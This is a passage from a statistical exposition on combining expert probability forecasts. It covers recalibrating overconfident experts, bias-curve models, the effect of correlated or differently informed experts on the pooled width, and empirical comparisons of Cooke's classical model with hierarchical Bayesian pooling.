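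The four experts in the Arkansas health insurance study needed large corrections. Each answered ten calibration questions, such as the ratio of uninsured children in Arkansas to uninsured children in Louisiana (the true answer was 0.66). About 10% of the panel's 40 intervals should have missed the true answer, but 58% did. Expert 3, the most accurate, missed 30%. The median correction factors ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 on the lower side and from 2.0 to 11.4 on the upper side, with expert 1 near the top of both ranges.

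A factor of 11.4 turns an upper distance of 5 points into one of 57. For a rate that cannot exceed 100, a forecast that wide gives little information beyond its median. On the question about adolescents' check-ups, the correction widened expert 1's distribution so much that it overlapped considerably with the other three. The apparent disagreement was therefore partly due to expert 1's unjustified certainty.

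Other panels have been overconfident too. In the chronic wasting disease study, just over half of the answers fell outside the experts' 90% intervals, and for two of the 14 experts, 80% did. Hartley and French say they have not seen a consistently underconfident panel outside simulated data.

Their method assumes that an expert's factor is the same on the calibration questions and the real ones. That is reasonable when the expert answers all of them in one sitting, but an expert who gets feedback over several years may improve. The questions must also be on similar scales, because multiplying a distance means something different for a quantity that ranges over several powers of ten. The method does not correct the median, because with only three quantiles per question, also estimating a shift in the median would make the result depend almost entirely on the priors. When Hartley and French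 used all five of the Arkansas quantiles and multiplied each median by its own factor, the pooled cumulative curve for the check-ups question moved by at most 0.09.

### What overconfidence does to the pool

Overly narrow intervals affect the revised forecasts more than the consensus. Suppose many analysts each state a standard deviation of 1 for their own region, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the regions differ with $\tau=2$. The stated means then have a variance of 8. The planner subtracts the stated variance of 1 and estimates $\tau^2$ as 7 instead of 4. The total, $s_j^2+\tau^2$, is still 8, so the consensus and its standard deviation are correct.

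The shrinkage factor should be $4/8$, so that each forecast moves halfway to the consensus, but the planner calculates $1/8$. The revised forecast for each region then has a stated standard deviation of about 0.9, while its actual errors have a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the widths of the input forecasts had matched their actual errors, the revision would have reduced the errors' standard deviation to 1.4. The estimate of $\tau$ includes the excess error, so the error looks like a difference between regions.

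In the national case, where $\tau$ measures only unacknowledged errors, this is what the planner wants $\tau$ to do. Overconfidence still distorts the consensus if some analysts are more overconfident than others, because a single $\tau$ adds the same amount to everyone's variance. A confident but inaccurate analyst such as expert 1 would keep too much weight, and only an individual correction can fix that.

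When a source's distribution comes from a fitted model, you can sometimes detect understated uncertainty without calibration questions. Chemaly and colleagues found that smooth model streams could not pass within the quoted measurement errors of the observed tracks, so they added an extra error to each fit and estimated its size from the data. The quoted errors averaged 1.08 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years), and the extra error averaged 3.12. The total error was about three times the quoted error. Some of the excess probably came from measuring the tracks in separate slices, which could jump from one to the next, and some from parts of the galaxy that the model left out.

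Widening a report can also make it impossible to divide out the prior. Each of the five identical reports has a variance of 2, and the projection used as its prior has a variance of 4. Inflating the report's standard deviation by a factor of 1.5 raises its variance to 4.5, which is larger than the prior's, so the division gives a negative variance. The planner could divide first and then widen, but calibration questions measure the accuracy of the whole report, not of the survey inside it.

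### Bias that depends on the true value

One way around this conflict is to learn directly how an expert's answers relate to the truth, instead of treating the report as a density. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020) did this in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* to estimate the status of fish stocks, which is a stock's current biomass as a fraction of what it would be without fishing. About 80% of exploited stocks have no formal assessment, so managers often rely on experts.

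In an earlier experiment by Chrysafi, six experts, from beginners to specialists, judged the status of 20 stocks using only the sparse data that a poorly studied fishery would have. They tended to overestimate the status of depleted stocks and underestimate that of healthy ones. An inflation factor cannot correct this pattern, because the centre of the distribution needs to move up for healthy stocks and down for depleted ones.

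Perälä and colleagues describe each expert by a curve. If stock $i$ has true status $x_i$, expert $j$'s stated mean $m_{ji}$ varies around a typical answer $g_j(x_i)$:

$$m_{ji}\sim\text{Beta}\big(g_j(x_i)\,\eta_{ji},\;(1-g_j(x_i))\,\eta_{ji}\big),\qquad g_j(x)=x+b_j(x).$$

The function $b_j$ is the expert's bias at each true value. Its prior is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves, so the bias can take almost any shape but must be similar for similar stocks. $\eta_{ji}$ measures how closely the answers follow the curve. In one version, it equals the expert's claimed precision multiplied by a reliability factor that the model estimates, and a factor below 1 indicates overconfidence. Another version ignores the claimed precision. Experts with similar experience can share an average curve.

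To correct a new answer, the analyst uses the curve to find the true status at which the expert would typically give that answer. Suppose an expert's typical answer is $0.2+0.6x$ when the true status is $x$. An answer of 0.35 then points to a true status of 0.25, and an answer of 0.5 needs no correction. If the expert's answers scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1, the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of $0.1/0.6$, or about 0.17. A flatter line makes the corrected estimate less precise, and if the line is horizontal, the expert's answers carry no information about the true status.

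A hidden prior produces this kind of line. Over many forecasts, the five analysts who averaged their surveys with a projection of zero would state half the true growth rate on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Inverting that line turns a stated 2 into an estimate of 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the same result as dividing by the prior. The planner could do this without knowing the prior. Experts who started from a middling guess and adjusted it too little could have produced the fisheries pattern in the same way.

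Perälä and colleagues tested their models by leaving out each stock in turn and predicting its status from the other stocks. The score below is the average logarithm of the probability density at the true status. A uniform distribution, which represents no information about the status, scores 0.

| Method | Average score | Share of 90% intervals containing the true status |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with bias curves | 0.17 | 80% |
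| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.03 | 95% |
| Uniform distribution | 0 | 95% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | −1.33 | 40% |
| Six experts separately, uncorrected | −6.81 to −0.01 | 35% to 100% |

None of the six experts beat the uniform distribution on their own, so calibration recovered information that was hidden in their raw statements. The gain is small, since a score of 0.17 means a density at the truth about 1.18 times that of the uniform distribution. The best model's intervals were also somewhat too narrow.

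The winning version of the model used the experts' stated means but ignored their stated precision. Its prior allowed an expert's answer to be unrelated to the truth. Four experts had sensible, rising curves, but the model estimated so much noise for the other two that it largely discounted them.

One version scored −1.36, worse than the best uncorrected expert, because a single very bad answer about one stock skewed its results. Versions that shared information between similar experts were less vulnerable to this. A weakness of the test is that the "true" status of 18 of the 20 stocks was an estimate from a detailed assessment, and only the status of the two simulated stocks was known exactly.

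### Should an analyst change what an expert said?

Some practitioners object to all such corrections because an expert who signs a forecast is accountable for it, and that accountability weakens if someone else multiplies the interval by eleven before using it. Hartley and French also report that Kadane and Fischhoff showed certain ways of recalibrating a coherent expert lead to mathematical contradictions.

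Hartley and French answer that their kind of correction falls outside that analysis, and that real experts are often incoherent anyway. On accountability, they reply that a decision maker who knows the experts are miscalibrated and does nothing may be "wilfully ignoring useful information". They accept that recalibration is unwise in some contexts. One alternative is to leave every statement unchanged and give inaccurate experts less weight, but that discards what those experts knew along with their faulty intervals.

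The reply is stronger from the supra-Bayesian point of view, which treats an expert's statement as data. A correction then describes how the planner interprets the data and leaves the statement unchanged. Perälä and colleagues treat experts as "faulty or uncalibrated measurement devices", and on that view correcting an expert's distribution is as legitimate as subtracting two degrees from the reading of a thermometer known to run high.

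Experts who expect the analyst to triple the width of their intervals may state narrower ones, and Perälä and colleagues warn that some may stop answering truthfully. Experts may also already know some of the calibration answers. If they adjust their judgements after seeing past errors, the old correction would overshoot. The planner can reduce these risks by explaining the procedure before asking for any forecasts, and by publishing each expert's original distribution beside the corrected one, with the calibration record used to make the correction.

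## When more sources make the pooled belief sharper

Five forecasts leave the planner fairly uncertain, and each additional one costs money. How much a sixth or a hundredth forecast helps depends on which result the planner wants to narrow and on whether the new analysts have evidence the others lack.

### Three widths

Suppose each analyst covers a separate region and states a standard deviation of 1, and the planner knows that $\tau$ is 2. Each forecast's mean varies around $\mu$ with variance $2^2+1^2=5$. With a flat prior on $\mu$, the posterior standard deviation of $\mu$ after $J$ forecasts is $\sqrt{5/J}$. Growth in an unstudied region also varies around $\mu$ with variance 4, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{4+5/J}$.

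Now suppose the same numbers are forecasts of one national figure, and the planner uses the median-and-width model. The consensus median has a variance of $5/J$. Adding the typical expert's own variance of 1 gives the pooled belief a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+5/J}$.

| Number of sources | Standard deviation of $\mu$ | Forecast for a new region | Consensus of medians and widths |
|---|---|---|---|
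| 5 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.06 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 2.01 | 1.02 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only the uncertainty about $\mu$ shrinks toward zero as analysts are added, and halving it takes four times as many. The forecast for a new region cannot become narrower than the spread across regions, and the consensus of medians and widths cannot become narrower than the typical expert's forecast. A planner with 100 forecasts who used the first column to size a substation in an unstudied region would plan for a 95% range 0.9 points wide instead of the correct 7.9.

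The same arithmetic shows whether to pay for more forecasts or better ones. If the five analysts could forecast their regions perfectly, the standard deviation of $\mu$ would fall only from 1.00 to 0.89, whereas adding two analysts of the current accuracy would lower it to 0.85. If the regions were much more alike, with $\tau=0.5$, it would take 25 analysts of the current accuracy to match five perfect ones.

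### What the concentration theorem proves

Blomstedt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the belief about the consensus parameter narrows to a single value as sources accumulate. They treat each input distribution as a random observation. The population produces $\theta_j$, and source $j$'s method of analysis turns it into a report $\pi_j$. Source $j$ contributes one factor to the pool, the integral in their update rule, and $\ell_j(\varphi)$ is the logarithm of that factor. The proof compares any candidate value $\varphi$ with the best-fitting value $\varphi_0$. After $J$ sources, the log-odds of $\varphi$ against $\varphi_0$ have moved from their starting value by

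$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[\ell_j(\varphi)-\ell_j(\varphi_0)\big].$$

If the sum falls without limit for every $\varphi$ other than $\varphi_0$, all the probability ends up on $\varphi_0$.

For example, if the true centre is 3%, each forecast from the analysts in the table lowers the log-odds of 4% against 3% by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45. After five forecasts, there is a 31% chance that the evidence favours 4% over 3%. The chance falls to 16% after 20 forecasts and about 1% after 100.

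The theorem requires the terms in the sum to be independent. Their variances $\sigma_j^2$ must also satisfy $\sum_j\sigma_j^2/j^2<\infty$, which is always true when the variances stay below some fixed limit. The theorem needs this condition because the sources work in different ways, so the terms have different distributions and the simplest law of large numbers does not apply. The same $\varphi_0$ must be the best fit for every source, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the hyperprior must give it nonzero probability. Blomstedt and colleagues prove the theorem for a parameter with finitely or countably many possible values, and refer to textbooks for the continuous case.

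For the belief to concentrate, the sources must also remain informative on average, which these conditions don't guarantee. Suppose analyst $j$ states a standard deviation of $j$. All the conditions hold, but with $\tau=2$ the weights $1/(j^2+4)$ never add up to more than about 0.66 however many analysts join, so the standard deviation of $\mu$ never falls below 1.23.

The revised forecasts for individual regions do not narrow to a point, however many sources there are, because data from other regions cannot show where one region lies within the population. In the example, each analyst's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.92 with five sources and only to 0.90 with 100.

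### Settling on a wrong value

Under the theorem, the belief settles on the best-fitting value, which need not be the true one. If 100 analysts of national growth all use the economic projection that adds one point, the planner ends up with a standard deviation of 0.22 around a value 4.5 standard deviations too high. The shared projection does not violate the independence condition, because once its error is fixed, the analysts' remaining errors are independent.

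A hidden prior that the experts share has a similar effect, because the theorem assumes that each report is a likelihood. That is why pooling the reports of the 50 analysts, who had all started from the same government projection, produced a very narrow belief around half the growth that their surveys found.

The belief can also narrow when no single value fits every source. Suppose 80 analysts cover rural regions, where growth centres on 2%, and 20 cover urban regions, where it centres on 6%. A model that treats them all as one population gives an estimate of 2.8%. With 50 analysts of each kind, the estimate would be 4%. The planner would be confident in both cases, even though the estimate depends on how many analysts of each kind were invited.

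### A width that never reaches zero

In the model of Wilson and colleagues, adding experts also makes the estimates of the consensus median and the two typical distances more precise, so these parameters concentrate. The analyst builds the distribution of the unknown quantity from them, and that distribution keeps its width. Wilson and colleagues describe it as desirable that the variance of the decision maker's distribution does not tend to zero as the number of experts grows. This is compatible with the concentration result, which concerns the parameters.

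The pooled distribution should stay wide as more experts are added if they all face the same unavoidable uncertainty, such as next winter's weather, but it should narrow if each has studied different evidence.

### Errors that every source shares

Most real panels are somewhere between these extremes, with some errors in common and others separate. For a national figure $T$, write analyst $j$'s mean as

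$$m_j=T+b+e_j+f_j,$$

where $b$ is an error that all the analysts share, with variance $\beta^2$. The analyst's own unacknowledged error $e_j$ has variance $\tau^2$, and the error $f_j$ that the stated standard deviation covers has variance $s^2$. Averaging over the analysts reduces the separate errors but leaves $b$ untouched. With a flat prior on $T$, the planner's variance is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\beta^2+\frac{\tau^2+s^2}{J}.$$

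With $\beta=1$, $\tau=2$ and $s=1$, the standard deviation is 1.41 for five analysts, 1.12 for 20 and 1.02 for 100, as in the last column of the first table. It stays above 1 however many analysts there are. The median-and-width model in effect treats the experts' stated uncertainty as an error they all share.

A shared error makes the analysts' errors correlated. Here the correlation $\rho$ between any two of them is $1/(1+4+1)=1/6$. Dividing one analyst's variance by the panel's gives the number of independent analysts that the panel is worth:

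$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

Five analysts provide as much information as 3.0 independent ones, 20 as much as 4.8, and 100 as much as 5.7. As the panel grows, the equivalent number approaches $1/\rho$, which is six here. If the correlation $\rho$ were 0.5, no panel would provide more information than two independent analysts.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem, mainly for sources whose errors are jointly normal. They found that the upper limits on a dependent panel's precision tend to be "remarkably low", and that the value of each further source can fall quickly. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, also worked out how many independent experts a dependent panel is equivalent to, and argued for training experts in ways that keep their opinions relatively independent.

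The formula also applies to probabilities of yes-or-no events. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives it for experts whose log-odds are normally distributed given the outcome. Suppose the planner gives an event a 50% chance, and two well-calibrated experts give it 70% and 80%. Kahn's model gives a pooled probability of 90% if their errors are independent, and 76% if the errors have a correlation of 0.95. In Kahn's simulations with up to ten experts, a rule that assumed independence did as well as the full model when the experts were independent. When the experts were correlated, the rule's scores dropped steeply as the number of experts grew.

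### When the correlated analysts differ in precision

Correlation between sources changes their weights as well as the width of the pooled distribution. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) developed a consensus model and found that, with normal distributions, the consensus is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

Suppose analyst A forecasts the national figure as 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and analyst C forecasts it as 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If the planner thinks these standard deviations are right and has a flat prior, the weight on each forecast depends on the correlation between the two errors.

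| Correlation between errors | Weight on A | Weight on C | Pooled mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |

At a correlation of 0.5, C's forecast adds nothing. At 0.8, the pooled mean lies below both forecasts, because C's error is largely a magnified copy of A's. If C is above A, both are probably too high, and the difference between them helps to estimate by how much. The belief narrows again, but this is justified only if the planner knows the correlation. A planner who assumed 0.8 when the true correlation was 0 would report a standard deviation of 0.89, but the actual error would have a standard deviation of 1.49.

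### Ten analysts from one school

When only the members of one school of thought share an error, the grouped model applies. Suppose there are $G$ groups with $n$ experts each. The groups' centres vary around $\mu$ with variance $\omega^2$, the experts' local quantities vary around their group's centre with variance $\tau^2$, and each forecast adds a variance of $s^2$. Averaging within a group leaves a variance of $\omega^2+(\tau^2+s^2)/n$, and averaging the groups divides it by $G$:

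$$\operatorname{Var}(\mu)=\frac{\omega^2}{G}+\frac{\tau^2+s^2}{Gn}.$$

The number of experts in each group appears only in the second term. With $\omega=1$ and $\tau^2+s^2=5$, a budget for 20 experts can buy quite different results:

| Arrangement of 20 experts | Standard deviation of $\mu$ |
|---|---|
| 1 school with 20 experts | 1.12 |
| 2 schools with 10 each | 0.87 |
| 4 schools with 5 each | 0.71 |
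| 20 schools with 1 each | 0.55 |

With only two schools, the standard deviation cannot fall below 0.71, no matter how many experts each school has. Four schools reach 0.71 with five experts each.

The formula also helps in deciding which experts to invite. In the earlier case, where one institute sends eight analysts and a rival school sends two, $\mu$ has a standard deviation of 1.05 with the same variances and the best weights. A ninth analyst from the institute would lower it to 1.04, a third from the rival school to 1.00, and one from a new school to 0.97. These figures exclude any error common to all the schools, which no choice of experts can remove.

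### How correlated real experts are

The largest body of evidence comes from a database of 45 expert studies at Delft University of Technology, which covers fields such as nuclear power, banking, volcanoes and health. The experts also answered calibration questions, so a statistician can compare their errors. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined all the studies and found that correlations between different experts were more common than correlations within one expert's answers. In the studies where experts were correlated, models that included the correlation gave better forecasts. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, likewise report that Bayesian methods that allow for correlation generally outperform mathematical methods that do not.

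These findings support including a correlation but do not determine its value for a particular panel. The planner could estimate that value from the analysts' errors on calibration questions. The estimate must use errors rather than answers, because accurate experts will give similar answers even if they share no mistakes.

Ten questions are too few to estimate the correlation between analysts' errors precisely. If two analysts' errors on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. A whole panel with correlations at the upper end would provide barely more information than one analyst, whereas with correlations near zero each new analyst would add almost as much as the first. Averaging over all ten pairs in a panel of five gives a more precise estimate, but less precise than ten separate estimates would give, because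 the pairs share analysts. The planner should calculate the pooled width for a low and a high correlation and see whether the decision changes.

### When a new forecast widens the pool

If the planner knows $\tau$ and the sources' separate errors are independent, every new source narrows the belief about $\mu$, because it adds a positive weight to the total. If the planner has to estimate $\tau$ from the forecasts, a new source can widen the belief.

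With only analysts A to D, the moment estimate of $\tau$ is 0.88, and $\mu$ has a standard deviation of 0.72. Adding E's forecast of 10 raises the estimate of $\tau$ to 1.50 and the standard deviation to 0.92. E has two opposite effects. It is another measurement of the centre, which on its own would lower the standard deviation to 0.71. It is also evidence that the regions differ more than the other four suggested, which makes every forecast a less reliable guide to the centre. The result depends on how far E's forecast is from the others:

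| E's forecast, with standard deviation 3 | Estimate of $\tau$ | Standard deviation of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 3.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.70 | 1.40 |

A forecast of about 7 leaves the width almost unchanged. Averaging over $\tau$ reduces the effect. With the half-normal hyperprior of scale 2, adding E's forecast of 10 raises the standard deviation from 0.94 to 1.03.

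A planner who averages over $\tau$ should still expect a new forecast to sharpen the belief about $\mu$. The variance of $\mu$ before seeing the forecast equals the average variance afterwards plus the variance of the revised mean, so the average variance afterwards cannot be larger. Only surprising forecasts widen the belief, and the widening is useful because it shows that a planner who had stopped at four analysts would have been too confident.

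### Experts who know different things

The calculations so far treat disagreement as a sign of error or of real differences between regions. But experts who forecast the same figure can also disagree because each knows something the others do not. The pooled distribution should then be sharper than any one expert's.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it come up heads on one flip, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the pooled probability should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, each flip doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1 and then to 4:1, and the pooled probability should be 4/5. If five forecasters each saw a separate flip come up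 heads, it would be 97%. Each forecaster gives 2/3 in every case, so the forecasts alone don't determine the pooled probability.

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, in *Partial Information Framework*, turn this idea into a model for continuous quantities as well as probabilities. All the forecasters start from one prior, and each sees part of the total information about the unknown. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of the prior variance that each forecaster's information removes, and let $r$ be the overlap between two forecasters, measured on the same scale. For two equally informed forecasters, the best estimate moves away from the prior mean by

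$$\frac{2\delta}{\delta+r}$$

times the average distance that their own forecasts moved. The fraction of the prior variance that remains is $1-2\delta^2/(\delta+r)$. When the overlap is complete, $r=\delta$, the factor is 1 and the plain average is best. With less overlap, the pooled estimate moves further than the average.

The earlier example of surveys and a government projection fits this model. The projection is a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Two analysts each report growth of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so each analyst's variance is half the prior variance.

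| What the two analysts know | Overlap $r$ | Pooled mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used the same survey | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Each used a separate survey of equal size | 0.25 | 2.67 | 1.15 |
| One knows household growth exactly, the other industrial growth | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |

In the last row, total growth is the sum of a household part and an industrial part, which are independent and have equal variance. Each analyst knows one part and expects the other part to be zero on average, so together they know the total.

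The middle row gives the same answer as dividing each report by the projection and then counting the projection once. The hierarchical model can therefore produce a pool that lies beyond every forecast, if the planner first removes the shared prior. Pooling the two unadjusted reports, with no between-source spread and a flat prior, gives a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 1.00, which is wrong in all three cases.

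The 2014 paper concludes that averaging should work well for forecasters who collaborate closely and use similar sources, but that forecasters with separate sources need a combined probability more extreme than the average. It also proves that, except in trivial cases, moving an averaged probability slightly toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. Forecasters call this extremizing, and before this proof they had often used it simply because it worked.

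The later paper reports that, for calibrated forecasts, a weighted average is never the best combination of two or more different forecasts. The planner's formula for $\hat\mu$ is a weighted average, but it assumes a flat prior. A weighted average gets closer to the best combination as the shared prior becomes wider relative to the forecasters' own errors. The gap is large only when the prior contains substantial information, as the projection does.

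Satopää and colleagues tested their model on probabilities from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study of international political events, and on 416 students' guesses about the weights of 20 people in photographs. On both, the model beat standard methods that treat disagreement as measurement error. The students all saw the same photographs but could have used different clues in them.

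The planner's five forecasts are not enough to fit such a model. Estimating the overlaps requires each forecaster to answer several related questions. The number of overlaps also grows quickly with the size of the panel, from ten pairs among five forecasters to more than 86,000 among 416 students. The planner would instead have to judge the overlap by asking the analysts which data they used.

The argument also assumes that the forecasters are calibrated. Overconfident experts have already moved too far from the prior, and extremizing moves the pool further still. Kahn's model includes both effects. It gives each of $N$ similar experts a weight of $\kappa/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ on the log-odds scale, where $\kappa$ is 1 for a calibrated expert and smaller for an overconfident one. The pool is more extreme than the average forecast when these weights add up to more than one, that is, when

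$$N\kappa>1+(N-1)\rho.$$

Suppose five experts all give a probability of 70% to an event whose prior probability was 50%, and they are overconfident enough that $\kappa=0.5$. With a correlation of 0.2, the pooled probability is 76%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 67%, so the planner should be less confident than any of the five.

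## How the method performs against simpler pooling

Suppose again that all five analysts forecast one national figure. The planner can combine their distributions with either standard pool, using equal weights, or with either hierarchical model. One hierarchical model treats each forecast as an uncertain observation, here with $\tau=2$, and the other pools medians and widths. The last two columns of the table give the log score, the natural logarithm of a pooled distribution's density at the growth rate that occurred. Higher scores are better.

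| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of growth above 8% | Log score if growth is 4% | Log score if growth is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4.80 | 3.31 | 15% | −1.89 | −3.59 |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.60 | 1.22 | 0.02% | −1.17 | −7.62 |
| Uncertain observations | 4.08 | 1.12 | 0.02% | −1.03 | −7.20 |
| Medians and widths | 4.80 | about 2.0 | 5% | −1.69 | −2.89 |

The means differ because the weight on E's forecast of 10 depends on the rule. It is 20% in the linear pool and the consensus median, 9.6% in the uncertain-observation model, and 3.3% in the logarithmic pool, where stated precision alone sets the weights.

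The standard deviations differ because the rules handle disagreement differently. The linear pool's variance of 10.96 includes 7.76 for the scatter of the analysts' means, while the median-and-width model adds only 1.94 for uncertainty about the consensus median. As long as $\tau$ is fixed, disagreement doesn't affect the width of the other two, so moving E's forecast from 10 to 20 would change their means but not their standard deviations.

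The logarithmic pool and the uncertain-observation model have similar widths here only by coincidence. If five more analysts sent the same five forecasts, the uncertain-observation model's standard deviation would fall to 0.79 because it treats the added forecasts as new evidence, while the logarithmic pool's would stay at 1.22.

The two narrow distributions score best if growth is 4% and by far the worst if it is 8%. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence about which rule is better, and a fair test needs many questions.

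### Tests on questions with known answers

Wilson and colleagues tested the median-and-width model on calibration questions. In the embankment dam study, 11 experts had answered 11 such questions, and the average log scores were as follows.

| Forecaster | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical model | −0.68 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | −1.70 |
| Best single expert | −2.78 |
| Average of the 11 experts | −5.06 |
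| Worst single expert | −8.14 |

A difference of 1.02 means that the hierarchical model's density at the true answer was typically 2.8 times the linear pool's. The model achieved this without correcting for the experts' overconfidence, although all 11 gave intervals that were too narrow. Its own intervals were much wider, and every true answer fell within the body of the pooled distribution.

Beating individual experts is an easy test, because even a linear pool with equal weights always scores at least as well as its members do on average. This follows from the fact that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The comparison with the linear pool is more informative, but it covers only 11 questions, and one bad miss can dominate the average log score. For example, a normal forecast that misses by six standard deviations loses 18 points, which lowers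 an 11-question average by 1.6.

Wilson and colleagues ran the model on all 45 studies in the Delft database, which contain more than 7,000 expert distributions. They compared its log scores with those of a randomly chosen expert, the equally weighted linear pool, and the classical model, a linear pool that gives more weight to experts who did well on calibration questions. To keep the comparison fair, they scored the classical model on each question using weights based on the other questions. The posterior probability that the hierarchical model has the higher mean score was 0.9999 against the random expert, 0.999 against equal weights, and 0.66 against the classical model.

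These probabilities measure how sure we can be that a difference exists, not how large it is. The result against equal weights is strong. The hierarchical and classical models nearly tied, since a probability of 0.66 corresponds to an average difference of only about 0.4 standard errors. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that the hierarchical model outperforms the classical one.

The tie still counts in the hierarchical model's favour, because that model needs no calibration questions. Wilson and colleagues also left out the grouping of experts, so they consider the result a conservative estimate of what the model can do. However, they used only one scoring rule, and it is not the one that the classical model's weights are designed to maximise.

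The tests don't cover the uncertain-observation model, and a planner should be more cautious about trusting it when a panel answers only one question. Hartley and French report that early Bayesian models, which treated experts as exchangeable and ignored calibration, often gave very narrow, overconfident results.

### Two case studies with wider intervals

Hartley and French compared their own model with the linear pool and the classical model on two panels, but say they did not aim to show that theirs is superior. Their model groups the experts, widens overconfident intervals and then pools medians and widths. For the Arkansas question about adolescents' check-ups, the three methods gave these quantiles:

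| Method | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 10.4 | 20.8 | 36.4 |
| Classical model | 10.0 | 19.1 | 26.0 |
| Hartley and French | 7.8 | 23.8 | 41.6 |

The classical model gave expert 3 a weight of 77%, expert 2 a weight of 23%, and the other two no weight. Expert 1, who was confident the rate would be above 30, therefore had no influence. The linear pool had more than one peak. Hartley and French's distribution had a single peak between those peaks, closer to the lower one, and heavier tails.

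Across the 18 questions that all four experts answered, Hartley and French's 90% intervals were 42 points wide on average, compared with 37 for the linear pool and 33 for the classical model. On four questions, the linear pool's interval was wider than Hartley and French's.

Wider pooled intervals are probably more realistic, since 58% of the true answers to the calibration questions fell outside the experts' 90% intervals. The study cannot confirm this, however. The check-ups question, for instance, asks what the rate would have been in 2020 without a foundation's grant programme, which nobody can observe once the programme has run.

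In the chronic wasting disease study, Hartley and French's distributions again had broader tails on most questions. The exception was the question about wild and farmed deer. Expert 12's low estimate gave the linear pool a long lower tail on that question, while the classical model's distribution had no such tail. Hartley and French's distribution kept some of the tail, but the grouping made it fall away much faster.

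### The case for weighting experts by performance

Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s. For each expert, the analyst counts how many true answers fell into each of the four ranges that the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles mark out. A calibrated expert should have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers in them over the long run. If there are $N$ questions and a fraction $s_k$ of the answers fell in range $k$, which has probability $p_k$, the analyst computes

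$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\log\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least as large as the one observed, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose ten answers are split 1, 4, 5 and 0 across the four ranges scores 0.68. With a split of 3, 2, 3 and 2, half the answers miss the 90% interval and the score is 0.014.

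The analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions, and uses the product to set the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the pool the best combined score.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, argue that analysts should treat experts' distributions as scientific data and check them against real outcomes. They collected 49 studies with 516 experts. In each study, they set the experts' weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and scored the pool on the rest, averaging over many splits. The weighted pool had a better combined score than the equally weighted pool in 42 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of the weighted pool scoring better in 42 or more studies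 would be less than one in five million.

The weighted pool performed better than equal weights because it was sharper, although its average accuracy score on the held-out questions was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54). Cooke and colleagues measured success by the product of accuracy and information, which the classical model was built to maximise, while Wilson and colleagues used the log score. Neither test shows which method a planner with a different objective should prefer.

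Cooke and colleagues also checked whether experts differ in skill. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to each question among the members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differ only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck would produce only two or three such studies. The researchers conclude that any method that ignores performance rests on a false assumption.

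That criticism applies to the median-and-width model without inflation factors. But even if experts differ in skill, ten questions may be too few to measure the differences, and poorly measured weights can perform worse than equal ones.

In the same studies, the simple average of the experts' medians was typically 1.29 times as far from the truth as the median of the equally weighted linear pool, and 1.58 times as far as the median of a performance-weighted pool. This counts against the median-and-width model, because its consensus median is close to a simple average. In the planner's example, the model's consensus median is 4.8, while the median of the linear pool is 4.0, because one extreme forecast moves an average much more than a median.

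Cooke and colleagues also strongly criticize averaging quantiles. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged interval runs from 5 to 6, which both experts consider almost impossible. The median-and-width model avoids this mistake with two experts because it adds the uncertainty about the consensus median. With the plug-in formula, its interval would run from about −2.7 to 13.7. With 200 experts split evenly between these two intervals, the uncertainty about the median shrinks, and the model's interval would run from 4.7 to 6.3.

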